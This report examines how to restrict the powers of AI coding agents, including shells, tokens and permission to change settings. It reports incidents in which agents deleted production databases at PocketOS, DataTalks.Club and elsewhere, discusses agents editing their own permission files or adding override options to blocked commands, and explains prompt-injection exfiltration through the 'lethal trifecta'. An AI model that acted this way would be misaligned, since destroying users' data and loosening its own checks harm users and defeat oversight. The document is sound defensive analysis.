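Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that they have no scopes and that each one is effectively a master key. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and that customers can limit a project token to one environment. There is also OAuth, a standard way for users to give an outside application specific permissions without sharing a password. He admits that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

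Both men have a point. A token limited to staging should have prevented the agent from deleting a production volume. But Crane wanted a token for managing web addresses. Abdelwahab describes account, workspace and project tokens that differ in where they apply, and he mentions no way to restrict them to one kind of action. If the addresses belonged to the production system, a project token limited to production could probably still have deleted the volume. OAuth permissions are more specific, but Railway designed them for outside applications.

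Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have worked whatever the token's scope. The agent sent the request as a shell command, so removing the shell would also have worked if the agent had no other tool for sending web requests.

#### Recovery and Railway's response

On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

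Reports differ on how much data PocketOS got back. Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) calls the recovery apparently complete and reproduces a 27 April post in which Crane reports that Railway has recovered the data, without saying whether any was missing. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* also reports the recovery. Techzine writes that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, but its article may be out of date, since it does not mention Railway's recovery and describes the same situation as Crane's first post. The evidence favours a full or nearly full recovery, but the claim that nothing was lost comes from the company whose service deleted the data.

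Railway had the data because it keeps separate copies at another site in case of a hardware failure or a disaster. Abdelwahab says the deletion also hid the ordinary backups from the customer, so they looked unavailable. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announces that volume deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, and gives the agent's deletion of a production database as the reason. Users already had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made in the web dashboard, but API deletions had taken effect at once. Another customer had already run into this difference after a volume was deleted on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread about that case on Railway's support forum, an employee explains that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent.

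The delay works equally well whether the request comes from a confused agent, a hijacked one or a tired engineer, and it doesn't require anyone to predict which token an agent might find. But it only helps if someone notices the deletion in time. The PocketOS agent acted on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopened. The delay also doesn't help if an agent overwrites records or sends them to a stranger.

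Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, instead of the raw API. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the server issues short-lived tokens that are never stored in a file. This would have blocked the route the PocketOS agent took. An agent can still use an approved tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab goes too far when he adds that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

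### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a trusted service that uses or issues credentials for the agent, so that the agent never holds a lasting one. Kenney and colleagues, who work for the company Corvic AI, describe a version in which the agent holds no credential at all. If the agent fixing the refund bug had such a broker, sending the fix would go like this:

1. Before the agent starts, an administrator stores the GitHub token in the broker. The stored record, called a connector, also contains GitHub's address and the way GitHub expects to receive the token.
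2. The agent receives the connector's name, but not the token.
3. When the fix is ready, the agent asks to submit it through that connector.
4. The broker checks the request against its policy, which might allow this agent to submit proposed fixes but not to change the repository's settings.
5. If the policy allows the request, the broker adds the token and sends the request to GitHub's address.
6. The broker passes GitHub's answer back to the agent without the token.

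The model never receives the token, so it cannot reveal it, even if a malicious bug report contains instructions to do so. The token is also absent from the chat history and the agent's memory. The broker attaches it only to requests for GitHub's address, so if the agent sends a request to an attacker's website, the site has no token to read.

The broker has to run outside the agent's environment for this to work. If it ran on the same machine and under the same account as the agent, an agent with a shell might be able to read the broker's files.

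### What the vault evaluation tested

On 27 September 2026 Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, their company's broker, using their own customer account. They ran a fixed set of checks from inside the sandbox where agents' code runs, looking for any trace of the credential. They wrote down the expected result of each check beforehand.

There were two experiments, each with one connector. One used GitHub, and the other used FRED, an economic data service. Across both, Kenney and colleagues scored 16 checks:

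- Five tested whether the vault attached the credential only to requests for the right service.
- Ten looked for the credential, or a substitute for it, in places where the agent's code might find one. There were two checks each for environment variables, files, the code's own view of its requests, unrelated services, and the internal addresses from which a rented cloud machine can obtain credentials.
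- One tested whether the authorised connection actually worked.

All 16 gave the expected result. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained anything that looked like a key, and none of 12 common locations for credential files existed. The researchers also sent requests to three public websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and no credential came back. A request to GitHub succeeded under an authenticated identity, although the code that sent it contained no token. This shows that a working credential was in use, so the other results can't be explained by there being no credential to leak.

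The FRED connection failed because the vault was set up to send the key in a request header, a labelled line that accompanies a web request, while FRED expects the key in the web address. FRED therefore rejected the request for lack of a key. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately as a connection fault, since nothing leaked. Because of this failure, only the GitHub experiment shows the vault signing in to the right service while keeping the token from others.

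The result is believable but narrow. The product's makers ran sixteen hand-picked checks once, which can show that the vault worked as it should in those cases but not how often it would fail. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test what happens when a service redirects a request to another address or when an attacker has taken over the service. They also did not verify how the vault encrypts secrets or keeps customers apart, or examine its policy rules beyond the services in the test.

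Kenney and colleagues ran a fixed list of checks in their experiments. They did not put an AI agent under attack, and no model was trying to get around the vault. They say the most valuable next step is to run a standard prompt-injection test against a deployment that uses the vault.

### Misuse of an authorised connection

If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in a broker, the agent could not have found it in a stray file. But if PocketOS had also given the agent a connector that used the same account-wide token, the agent could still have asked the broker to delete the volume. Railway would have received a valid request unless a broker policy blocked such deletions.

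Kenney and colleagues make the same point in their risk ratings, which multiply likelihood by impact for a maximum score of 25. They estimate that the vault cuts the risk of a secret being pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, the risk of prompt injection through material the agent reads from 25 to 12, and the risk of a connector having too many permissions only from 20 to 15. These are the researchers' judgements about their own product, not measurements, but the order makes sense because hiding a token does not reduce what the service lets its holder do.

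A broker can also issue narrower authority for each job. Dantuluri and Sundi built a small broker that gives each agent a short-lived token covering only its own task, then simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker controlled an agent. The attacker could reach all 8,100 possible actions in the artificial environment when every agent shared one broad token, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker.

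That difference follows almost directly from the design, since the simulation gave one group of agents a master key and the other a list of one or two permitted actions. Dantuluri and Sundi also work for VotalAI, a company that sells a related product. Still, the simulation shows that the harm an agent can do need not grow with the size of the organisation, provided somebody can write the short list. Writing that list is hard in real work, because an agent fixing a bug may not know which services it needs until it has read the code.

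Dantuluri and Sundi examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used kits for building agents, and found that none limits an agent's authority in this way unless the developer adds the controls. They ran a working example in LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two.

Moving a company's keys from scattered files into a broker makes them easier to replace and monitor, but also means that a single break-in can expose all of them. In the October breach at Railway, the attackers started with a credential that Railway's build servers used to turn customers' code into running applications. It should have authorised only that work, but Cooper and colleagues found that an internal scheduling system accepted it as trusted. From there the attackers reached a machine that could decrypt customers' stored keys.

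Even a well-protected broker with a narrow policy cannot reliably tell whether a permitted action serves the user. For example, a stranger's text might lead the agent that may only comment on issue 745 to include a customer's details in its comment. The request would still go to the right address, under the right account, for an action the policy allows. To stop it, the broker would have to read the comment and judge whether the user wanted to publish those details.

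## System changes: effects that outlast the task

Cancelling an agent's token stops its next request but doesn't undo a setting the agent has already changed. That change may also affect people who never used the agent. The agent may have changed its own settings, the computer it runs on, or shared infrastructure, and each needs different protection.

### The agent's own settings

A coding agent's harness reads its rules from files. One file may list the commands the agent can run without asking, another may list the outside tools it can use, and a third may hold instructions about the project. These are often text files stored beside the code, so an agent that can edit the code can also edit its own rules unless something prevents it.

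Suppose the harness doesn't let the agent fixing the refund bug send code to the shared repository. If the agent can write to the settings file, it can remove that rule, and the harness will then let the code through. The agent needs neither a shell nor a new credential to do this, and it can remove any other limit in the file the same way. This can happen without an attacker, since a model trying to finish a job may treat a blocked command as a configuration fault and repair it.

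*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action by an agent beyond the minimum that the user's task requires. This definition covers both an agent that deletes an extra file by mistake and one that rewrites its own permissions. But the deletion happens once, while the new permissions apply to everything the agent does afterwards. That is a good reason to guard settings files more strictly than other files.

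*Agent approvals & security*, in OpenAI's Codex documentation, describes a workspace where the agent can write freely except in a few folders, including the one that holds Codex's configuration. Anthropic keeps a list of protected paths for Claude Code, including the agent's settings and the file that lists its tool servers. Users cannot approve edits to these paths in advance through their settings file, because the harness checks for protected paths before it checks the user's list of allowed actions. A mode that skips permission checks also removes this protection, and Anthropic recommends that mode only for isolated environments.

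Developers have found and patched flaws in this kind of protection. NIST's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail* lists one such flaw, in Claude Code, as fixed in version 2.1.2.

Keeping the rules where the agent cannot edit them is safer. Organisations using Claude Code can deliver managed settings from a server, and Anthropic states that user and project settings cannot override them. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI has an administrator's file that limits the allowed sandbox modes and excludes full access, so an agent that changed its local settings to request full access would not get it.

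Instructions and notes are harder to lock, because agents have good reasons to write them. Anthropic normally exempts the files where Claude Code records what it has learned, since without them it would start each session knowing nothing about the project. A mistaken or planted sentence in those notes can mislead the agent weeks later, but it cannot grant a permission, so the harness's rules still apply.

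### The host computer

Deleting a file does damage immediately, while the user may still be watching, but a changed setting may do nothing until another program reads it. For example, a shell startup file contains commands that run whenever a developer opens a terminal. If an agent adds a line to this file, the line may first run the next morning, under the developer's account and outside any sandbox that surrounded the agent. Security specialists call this kind of lasting change persistence.

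An agent can make a lasting change without malicious intent. Suppose the agent fixing the refund bug cannot download a library, so it changes the package manager's settings to use a different site. The library installs, the tests pass and the developer closes the session. A month later the developer installs an unrelated package, which also comes from the new site. Even if the developer approved the edit, the approval prompt showed only the changed line, not the later installations it would affect.

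Anthropic's protected paths extend beyond the agent's own settings because other files can also change what a program does later. They include shell startup files; settings for Git, package managers and code editors; and the files that define hooks (programs that run automatically when a developer records a new version of the code). The automatic reviewer in Claude Code also blocks an agent from pointing a package source at an outside site that doesn't fit the task.

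The same reviewer is more lenient about installing software and allows an agent to install packages that the project already declares as requirements. This still changes the developer's laptop, but a coding agent could hardly work without it, and a person has usually already decided that the project needs the package.

Changes to security settings are easy to overlook because they may not destroy anything or send data out. Switching off a firewall, for instance, causes no harm until somebody takes advantage of it. OpenAI's automatic reviewer therefore checks for "persistent security weakening" separately from data theft, searches for credentials and destructive actions. However, it reviews only actions that already need approval, such as a request to leave the sandbox. If the agent weakens the online shop's password rules while editing code in its workspace, the reviewer doesn't check the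 edit, and a colleague has to notice it before the code goes live.

Logs need protection because an agent that alters one removes evidence of what it did elsewhere, even if the change breaks nothing. Anthropic's reviewer lets the agent read the transcripts of its sessions but blocks it from writing to them. After a loss like the one at PocketOS, the session log is more reliable than the agent's own explanation only if the agent could not have edited the log.

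### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Engineers often manage servers, databases and networks through one program, such as the widely used Terraform, so a single command can change all of them. An engineer writes a description of the infrastructure they want, and Terraform creates it through a cloud provider. It records the resources it manages in a state file.

Terraform's "plan" command compares the description of the infrastructure with its recorded state and lists the differences. "Apply" makes the changes, and "destroy" deletes the resources listed in the state file. "Destroy" can remove a few test servers or a business's entire infrastructure, depending on which state file is in the folder.

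In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes losing the production database of DataTalks.Club, his community for people learning data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another project's website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the website to the Terraform setup that already ran the DataTalks.Club course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate. He had also recently changed computers, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one.

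Without the state file, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and planned to build all of it again. The agent's user later said in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that the plan contained about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He had switched off permission prompts, so the agent was already applying the plan by the time he realized this. He stopped the command, but it had already created some duplicates.

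He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. He did not notice that the agent had unpacked the old state file into the working folder, where it replaced the new one. The agent then proposed running "destroy", arguing that since Terraform had created the duplicates, removing them through Terraform would be simpler.

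| Stage | What the state file recorded | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First plan and apply | Nothing | Terraform began building a second copy of the infrastructure |
| Clean-up | The duplicates created so far | The agent deleted resources one at a time through AWS |
| "Destroy", after the agent unpacked the old file | The live course platform | Terraform deleted the live course platform |

The agent's argument was reasonable for the state file it had started with, but not for the one now in the folder. Grigorev thought the proposal was logical and let the command run. The command deleted the platform's network, servers and database, which held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores.

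Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The missing state file explains the duplicates but does not by itself explain the deletion. While the file was missing, "destroy" should have been able to remove only what Terraform had just created. The command became dangerous once the state file listing the live platform was restored. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* puts more weight on the broad permissions he had given the agent in a live environment. That diagnosis is more useful, because a credential limited to the new project's resources would have protected the course platform whichever state file the agent used.

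An approval prompt that showed only the command might not have saved the platform, because the user had already accepted the agent's reason for running it. A list of the resources to be deleted, including the live database, would have been more likely to save it. The user teaches Terraform, so lack of expertise does not explain the mistake.

AWS deleted the automatic snapshots of the database along with the database itself. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10 per cent to his bill. The support team found a snapshot that he could not see in his AWS account, and AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. These details come from Grigorev himself, but his report is credible because he blames himself for most of what went wrong.

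Afterwards he moved the state file to shared online storage, so that it would no longer be left behind when he changed computers. He set up backups that Terraform does not manage, and a nightly job that restores the latest backup and checks that it can query the copy. He also switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He notes that someone can still turn this off from the command line, so it mainly slows down an agent with the same access he has.

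He also stopped agents from running Terraform commands. An agent could still help produce a plan, but he would review it and run the commands himself. In the interview with Rootly, he lists backups, deletion protection and a separate Terraform project for the new website but does not mention this rule, so it is unclear whether he kept it.

### A live database used as a scratch copy

In July 2026 another developer reported losing a database to a command that was only supposed to compare two versions of it. *Incident 1676* in the AI Incident Database dates the loss to 28 July and identifies the model as Claude Opus 5. The developer had given the agent access to a personal website's live database and let it repair the table structure by itself.

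The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure. The version it used could work out what a database should look like by replaying earlier changes in a scratch database, which Prisma empties at the start of every run. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address instead of the scratch database's, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, Antipov (2026) reports that the website lost its user records, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma rebuilt most of the tables, but the rebuilt tables were empty. Two others were not restored because they were missing from the outdated history it replayed. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

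Both accounts rely on the developer's Reddit post, but Prisma's maker confirms the mechanism. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, on the company's blog, Madden (2026) writes that the tool wiped its scratch database without asking, and that its documentation could only warn users against giving the tool the live database's address.

At DataTalks.Club the agent chose an openly destructive command, and a replaced file changed what it would destroy. The July command was meant for planning but became destructive because it was given the wrong address, which makes that kind of accident harder to catch by inspecting commands. Anthropic's automatic reviewer now blocks Terraform's "destroy" by default, along with changes to the structure of live databases. To stop the July command, a reviewer would also need to know which address belonged to the live database and what Prisma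 does to a scratch database. A credential that worked only on a test database would have prevented the loss even if the reviewer knew neither.

Madden blames the tools rather than the agents for such losses. People could already make the same mistakes, and agents make them faster. He also thinks warnings work badly on agents, because when a tool blocks an unattended command, its error message often includes the option that overrides the block. An agent trying to make the command succeed may then add that option.

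Prisma 8 therefore has no scratch database. It calculates a change by comparing two written descriptions of the database's structure, without connecting to any database. Each planned change also specifies the database version it starts from, and Prisma won't run it on any other version. This is a sensible fix, although Madden is promoting his company's product. He admits that no tool can stop a program that has the database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command.

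### Proposing a change without applying it

Both losses support the same rule for shared infrastructure: an agent may propose a change but not apply it. If a team adopted this rule, a change to its servers might go like this:

1. The agent edits the written description of the infrastructure in a working copy.
2. A separate program produces a plan that names everything it would create, alter or delete.
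3. A person reads the plan and accepts or rejects it.
4. If the person accepts it, another program applies that plan, using a credential the agent never holds.

The last program has to apply the plan the person read, or apply nothing if the infrastructure or the state file has changed since. Otherwise a person could approve removing some duplicates and the program could delete the live platform, much as happened at DataTalks.Club. The single-action tokens in *Insuring Every Action* offer a similar safeguard.

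The agent also needs to be unable to cause damage while it prepares the proposal. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent researches a change and writes a plan but does not edit the source code until the user approves. It can still run commands to explore the system, and an automatic reviewer or a person, depending on the settings, normally checks those that do more than read. But if the user has made bypassing permissions an available option in a terminal session, Claude Code does not enforce plan mode's blocks there, and the agent has only an instruction not to make changes. The July command was an attempt to work out a change, so an agent that is only planning should have a read-only credential for the live system or no access to it.

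Telling an agent to wait does not separate proposing a change from applying it either. In *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, Nolan (2025) reported that a Replit agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Claude Code's automatic reviewer treats a user's "wait until I review" as a reason to block an action. But it rereads the conversation each time to find that limit, and Anthropic warns that the limit can be lost if the harness drops the message when shortening a long conversation.

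An agent may also apply its own proposal indirectly. Some teams use software that applies a change when somebody approves it or posts a particular comment, so an agent that can approve changes or post comments may be able to trigger it. By default, Anthropic's reviewer blocks such comments. It also stops the agent from approving its own changes or merging changes that no person has approved.

Madden describes a service from Prisma that would apply database changes on the agent's behalf. As of July 2026, Prisma had announced the service but not yet released it. It could test a change on a copy of the live database and make a backup before applying it. The agent would hold a token for requesting changes but not the database's own credentials. The agent could still request a harmful change, as it could with any credential broker, so someone would still need to read the plan.

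#### The cost in delay

An agent that proposes a change at midnight may have to wait until morning for someone to read it. The delay grows if the first attempt fails, because an agent that cannot apply its own changes needs a person for each new attempt. Some faults appear only when a cloud provider tries to carry out the change. During an outage, the wait could do more harm than the mistake the review was meant to prevent.

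In Rootly's interview, Grigorev says agents save him so much time that he does not want to return to doing everything by hand. For a larger team, he would put development and the live system in separate AWS accounts, and he considers it good practice to send live changes through an approval system. But he works alone, and he calls it "overkill" to submit a change and then approve it himself.

He is right that approving his own request adds no independent judgement, but it does add a pause. On 26 February, he saw from the number of resources in the first plan that it was wrong, but the agent was already applying it. If Terraform had waited for his approval, there would have been no duplicates to clean up.

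A team can reduce the delay by applying the rule only to the live system. The agent can then build, break and rebuild a test environment without asking, and a person reads only the version that works. This works only if the test environment is separate from the live system. At DataTalks.Club, the two shared a state file, so one "destroy" command applied to both.

### When changes can be undone

Much infrastructure is now described in files under version control, so a program such as Git stores every earlier version. If an agent makes a bad change, somebody can restore the old files and apply them again. This can make a ban on applying changes unnecessary, but only where reapplying the old files also repairs whatever the change damaged.

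Codex's defaults follow this reasoning for ordinary files. OpenAI recommends letting the agent write to folders that are under version control, but starting with read-only access in those that are not. Codex also keeps Git's own records read-only, so the agent cannot easily destroy earlier versions of files, as Claude Code reportedly did in September 2026.

Version control is not enough for the agent's own settings, because restoring the file removes any extra permissions but does not reverse what the agent did while it had them. An agent may reasonably suggest a new permission, but only a person should add it.

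Whether to ban an agent from changing the host computer depends on whether the machine is disposable. In a temporary container, an agent can install software and rewrite startup files freely. On a developer's laptop, a changed setting may go unnoticed for weeks while other programs act on it. The ban is worth keeping on the laptop for files that other programs act on, but it would be excessive for packages the project already requires.

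An agent's permission to change shared infrastructure should depend on whether the resource holds data. While Grigorev waited for AWS, he rebuilt the network and servers fairly quickly from their Terraform description, but the new database was empty because the description contained none of the students' work. An agent could therefore reasonably apply changes to servers that hold no data, provided a short interruption is acceptable. It should not be able to delete a database, even one with backups, until somebody has shown that the backups survive the deletion and can be restored. Anthropic's reviewer makes a related distinction, allowing an agent to delete jobs it created in the same session but not a resource holding data that it did not create, unless the user named that resource.

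An agent should not apply changes to access rules unsupervised, even though these are among the easiest settings to restore. If an agent opens a database to the public, one edit can close it again, but that won't recover any copies strangers made while it was open.

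## Why withhold these powers at the start instead of allowing and watching

Most agents will never open a database to strangers, so a deployer might prefer to grant all three powers on the first day, watch the agent, and revoke any power that causes trouble. The coding agent could test its fix for the refund bug right away, and the team would learn from real work which restrictions to impose.

The argument for withholding these powers during an agent's first weeks depends on four claims: nobody knows yet how often the agent will make a serious mistake, some mistakes cause irreversible losses, the agent can finish a harmful action before a person reacts, and access is easier to add later than to take back. Each claim is true of only some actions, so the argument supports some restrictions much better than others.

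### The failure rate is unknown at first

A deployer does start with some information. Anthropic and OpenAI had both described their models' tendency to act without permission before users reported the deletions, but a deployer can't tell from such a description how often an agent will do it.

A rate measured elsewhere would not transfer easily either. Liu and colleagues found that the same model ran an attacker's commands far more often in Cursor than in GitHub Copilot. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom similarly warn that small changes in wording can alter the result of an agent's security test and that such tests only partly capture real conditions.

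An agent's failure rate may be very low even if the deployer doesn't know it, so not knowing the rate isn't enough to justify a restriction. The case for one also depends on how much damage a failure would do and how long the deployer would need to learn the rate.

### How many clean runs would be enough

Suppose that letting an agent take a certain action without asking saves $0.50 per run, and that a harmful run costs $50,000. These figures are invented, but the method works with any others. The deployer should allow the action if:

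benefit per run > chance of harm per run × loss

The two sides are equal when the chance of harm is 0.50 ÷ 50,000, or 1 in 100,000.

A deployer could test an agent's safety by counting runs without harm. If the runs are independent and each has a chance p of causing harm, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound on p after n clean runs, which is about 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 clean runs.

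If somebody can undo the harm for $50, the same calculation gives a very different answer.

| | Nobody can undo the harm | Somebody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit per run | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Cost of a harmful run | $50,000 | $50 |
| Break-even chance of harm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Clean runs needed | About 300,000 | About 300 |
| Time needed at 200 runs a day | About four years | A day and a half |

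Gathering the evidence in the left-hand column on a live system is also expensive. An agent exactly at the break-even rate would cause three losses on average in 300,000 runs, costing $150,000, which is all the money the runs would have saved. Even an agent ten times safer would have about a one in four chance of causing at least one loss.

A deployer could reasonably object that 3/n is too strict, because it is an upper bound on the risk and an expected-loss rule should use a best estimate. Laplace's 18th-century formula gives such an estimate. If every possible rate of harm seemed equally likely beforehand, the estimated chance of harm after n clean runs is 1/(n + 2). About 100,000 clean runs would then be enough, or about 100 if the harm is reversible. Good reasons to expect a low rate would reduce the number further. The choice of formula changes the number of runs by a factor of three,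 much less than the factor of 1,000 that comes from being able to undo the harm.

The benefit matters just as much as the loss. If the action saved $50 per run, the break-even chance would be 1 in 1,000, and about 3,000 clean runs would be enough. This helps explain why giving a shell to a coding agent is easier to justify than giving one to a customer-service agent. However, the rule treats a $50,000 loss as no worse than 100,000 losses of 50 cents. A small company that could not survive the $50,000 loss should accept less risk than the formula allows.

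### Where a clean record misleads

The 3/n bound assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, but an attacker, who chooses the wording and timing of planted instructions, can make sure that they don't. If no attacker planted instructions during the first 300,000 runs, those runs provide almost no evidence about what happens when one does.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls a 95 per cent catch rate for prompt injections "very much a failing grade" by the standards of web security. If each attempt independently had a 5 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of stopping all of 60 attempts would be below 5 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures could succeed sooner.

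A new model also needs a new count, even if it is better than the old one on average. The deployer doesn't always choose when the model changes. In the session in which Sebastien Guillemot lost his home folder, Anthropic's harness had switched models partway through. Tools change too, and OpenAI's guide for security managers, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), gives the example of a connection to another service that is read-only today but gains write access after an update.

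Success at one task may be weak evidence about another. Ten thousand successful bug fixes are weak evidence that an agent can safely move a database, since it may never have touched one. Even many runs of the same task may be weaker evidence than they seem, because they can all miss the same hazard. If an agent works in one repository for a year without deleting a folder that contains links to live files, its handling of that hazard is still untested.

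Earlier experience still has some value after such a change. An agent that has handled one company's repositories well will probably handle a similar company's well too. But the deployer can't use the formula to work out how many of the old runs to count.

### Which losses somebody can undo

Some actions are by nature hard to reverse. Reading a customer's record changes nothing in the system, but if the agent passes the record to a stranger, nobody can undo the disclosure. OpenAI also warns that payments and changes to live systems may be difficult to reverse.

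In a less obvious example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing also commits the company to a contract. Conventional software would stop because its rules do not cover renewals, and an employee would recognise a new commitment and ask, but the agent may infer that the renewal is part of its job. A refund would not necessarily release the company from the contract.

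For other actions, reversibility depends on what the deployer has arranged. No deployer should count on a hidden copy like the ones that saved PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, but a separate backup that somebody has recently restored could move a deletion much closer to the right-hand column of the table. Mistakes also get harder to undo the longer they go unnoticed. Restoring last night's database is easy at nine in the morning but much harder a week later, when customers have placed thousands of new orders that the backup doesn't contain.

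Irreversibility is a strong reason to stop a new agent from sending private data or money, but a weak reason to stop it from rewriting files under version control. The deployer can sometimes choose between withholding the power to delete and paying for a way to undo deletions.

### Whether a person could intervene in time

Watching prevents harm only if the watcher can stop the agent before it finishes. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and one reported by a Claude Code user in September 2026 took less than two minutes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents can outpace human monitoring. They give no measurements, and two deletions do not show how often agents outpace the people watching them. But the claim needs little proof, since any program can delete a folder faster than a person can read the command.

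An agent's speed is a reason not to rely on someone who only watches. Approval prompts avoid this problem because the agent has to wait for an answer. Delays also avoid it, such as the 48 hours Railway now waits before deleting a volume. Watching can be enough when harm builds up slowly. If an agent leaves rented servers running, someone who checks the bill every day can limit the loss.

OpenAI adds a second measure alongside the blast radius to help deployers work out what a watcher would have to catch. This measure, the maximum completed effect, is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision.

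Requiring approval for one action doesn't stop an agent from causing harm in other ways. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customers' cases and drafts replies. If a person has to approve every reply, the agent can't send one on its own. But it has already read sensitive records by the time it asks, and it may be able to disclose them by another route, such as a web search that includes a customer's name and illness.

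In the refund bug example, withholding these powers limits the maximum completed effect, which is the most the agent can do before anybody makes another decision. With a shell, a token for the developer's whole account and permission to change settings, the agent might delete the shop's repository. If it can only read and edit files in a working copy, the worst it can finish is a bad edit, which a developer then accepts or rejects.

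The concept's main attraction is that the deployer can compare these outcomes on the first day without knowing how often the agent fails. However, it is hard to apply to something as open-ended as a shell. It is also only a definition, and OpenAI offers no data showing that companies that use it lose less.

### Taking access back

If a deployer grants all these powers at the start and changes its mind a month later, removing a tool from the harness may take only a minute but may not end the agent's access. OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. A token that a service has already issued may stay valid after the task ends, and cancelling a credential does not stop work already under way.

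People also tend to leave access in place. The best measurement of this comes from GitGuardian, which retested old leaked keys and found that most still worked. However, that test covered leaked keys in general, not specifically keys that deployers gave to agents.

Dependence can make access even harder to remove. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output and trust its actions. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. Such dependence is plausible. If a nightly job needs the agent's access to a database, removing that access breaks the job.

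Some access, however, is easy to take back. A token that expires after an hour doesn't need to be revoked, so a deployer can grant it more freely than a lasting key. Withholding access also has risks. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can lead people to use alternatives with less oversight. Similarly, the Codex user who reported losing 240 GB had stopped using the sandbox.

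### Powers that are worse together

The expected-loss rule considers one action at a time, but the harm an agent can do with one power often depends on which others it has. The best-known example is Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow instructions in the attacker's text to collect the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

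The refund bug can combine all three. The developer's credential gives access to private repositories, a member of the public may have written the bug report, and a shell with an internet connection can send data out. A deployer who approves each of these separately might find nothing wrong with any of them. A single tool can also combine all three. Willison points to GitHub's official tool server for agents, which could read both private repositories and issues filed by strangers, and could publish proposed changes.

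His evidence is stronger than most in this area. He names 14 products that this kind of attack affected between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. Vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the route data could leave by, which supports his claim that removing one of the three elements is enough to stop the theft. But researchers reported most of the flaws he lists, so the list shows that the attack works on real products, not how often criminals use it.

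Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the contents of the inbox.

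| Properties the agent keeps | What the deployer restricts | Why the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | The agent reads mail only from trusted senders | It never sees the spam |
| A and C | The agent works in a test environment without private data | It has nothing valuable to forward |
| A and B | The agent writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | It cannot send the data to the attacker |

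Each option limits what the assistant can do for the user in a different way, and an assistant that reads mail only from close friends is much less useful. Meta also allows an agent to switch between combinations during a session. For example, it could search the web first, then permanently lose its outbound connection before it opens internal systems.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected in *New prompt injection papers* (November 2025) that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that reads strangers' messages and edits a public help page, for example, has no private data to leak, but an attacker could use it to fill the page with false instructions. One of the rule's authors accepted the criticism, said Meta had changed the diagram, and described the rule as a minimum.

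Meta's rule also permits the combination of B and C that preceded the deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. For example, it allows an internal coding agent to change live systems with as little human involvement as possible, provided the agent reads only trusted material. No outsider appears to have misled the agents in either deletion, so filtering their input would not have helped. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. A deployer who follows it still has to consider whether the agent needs the power to delete.

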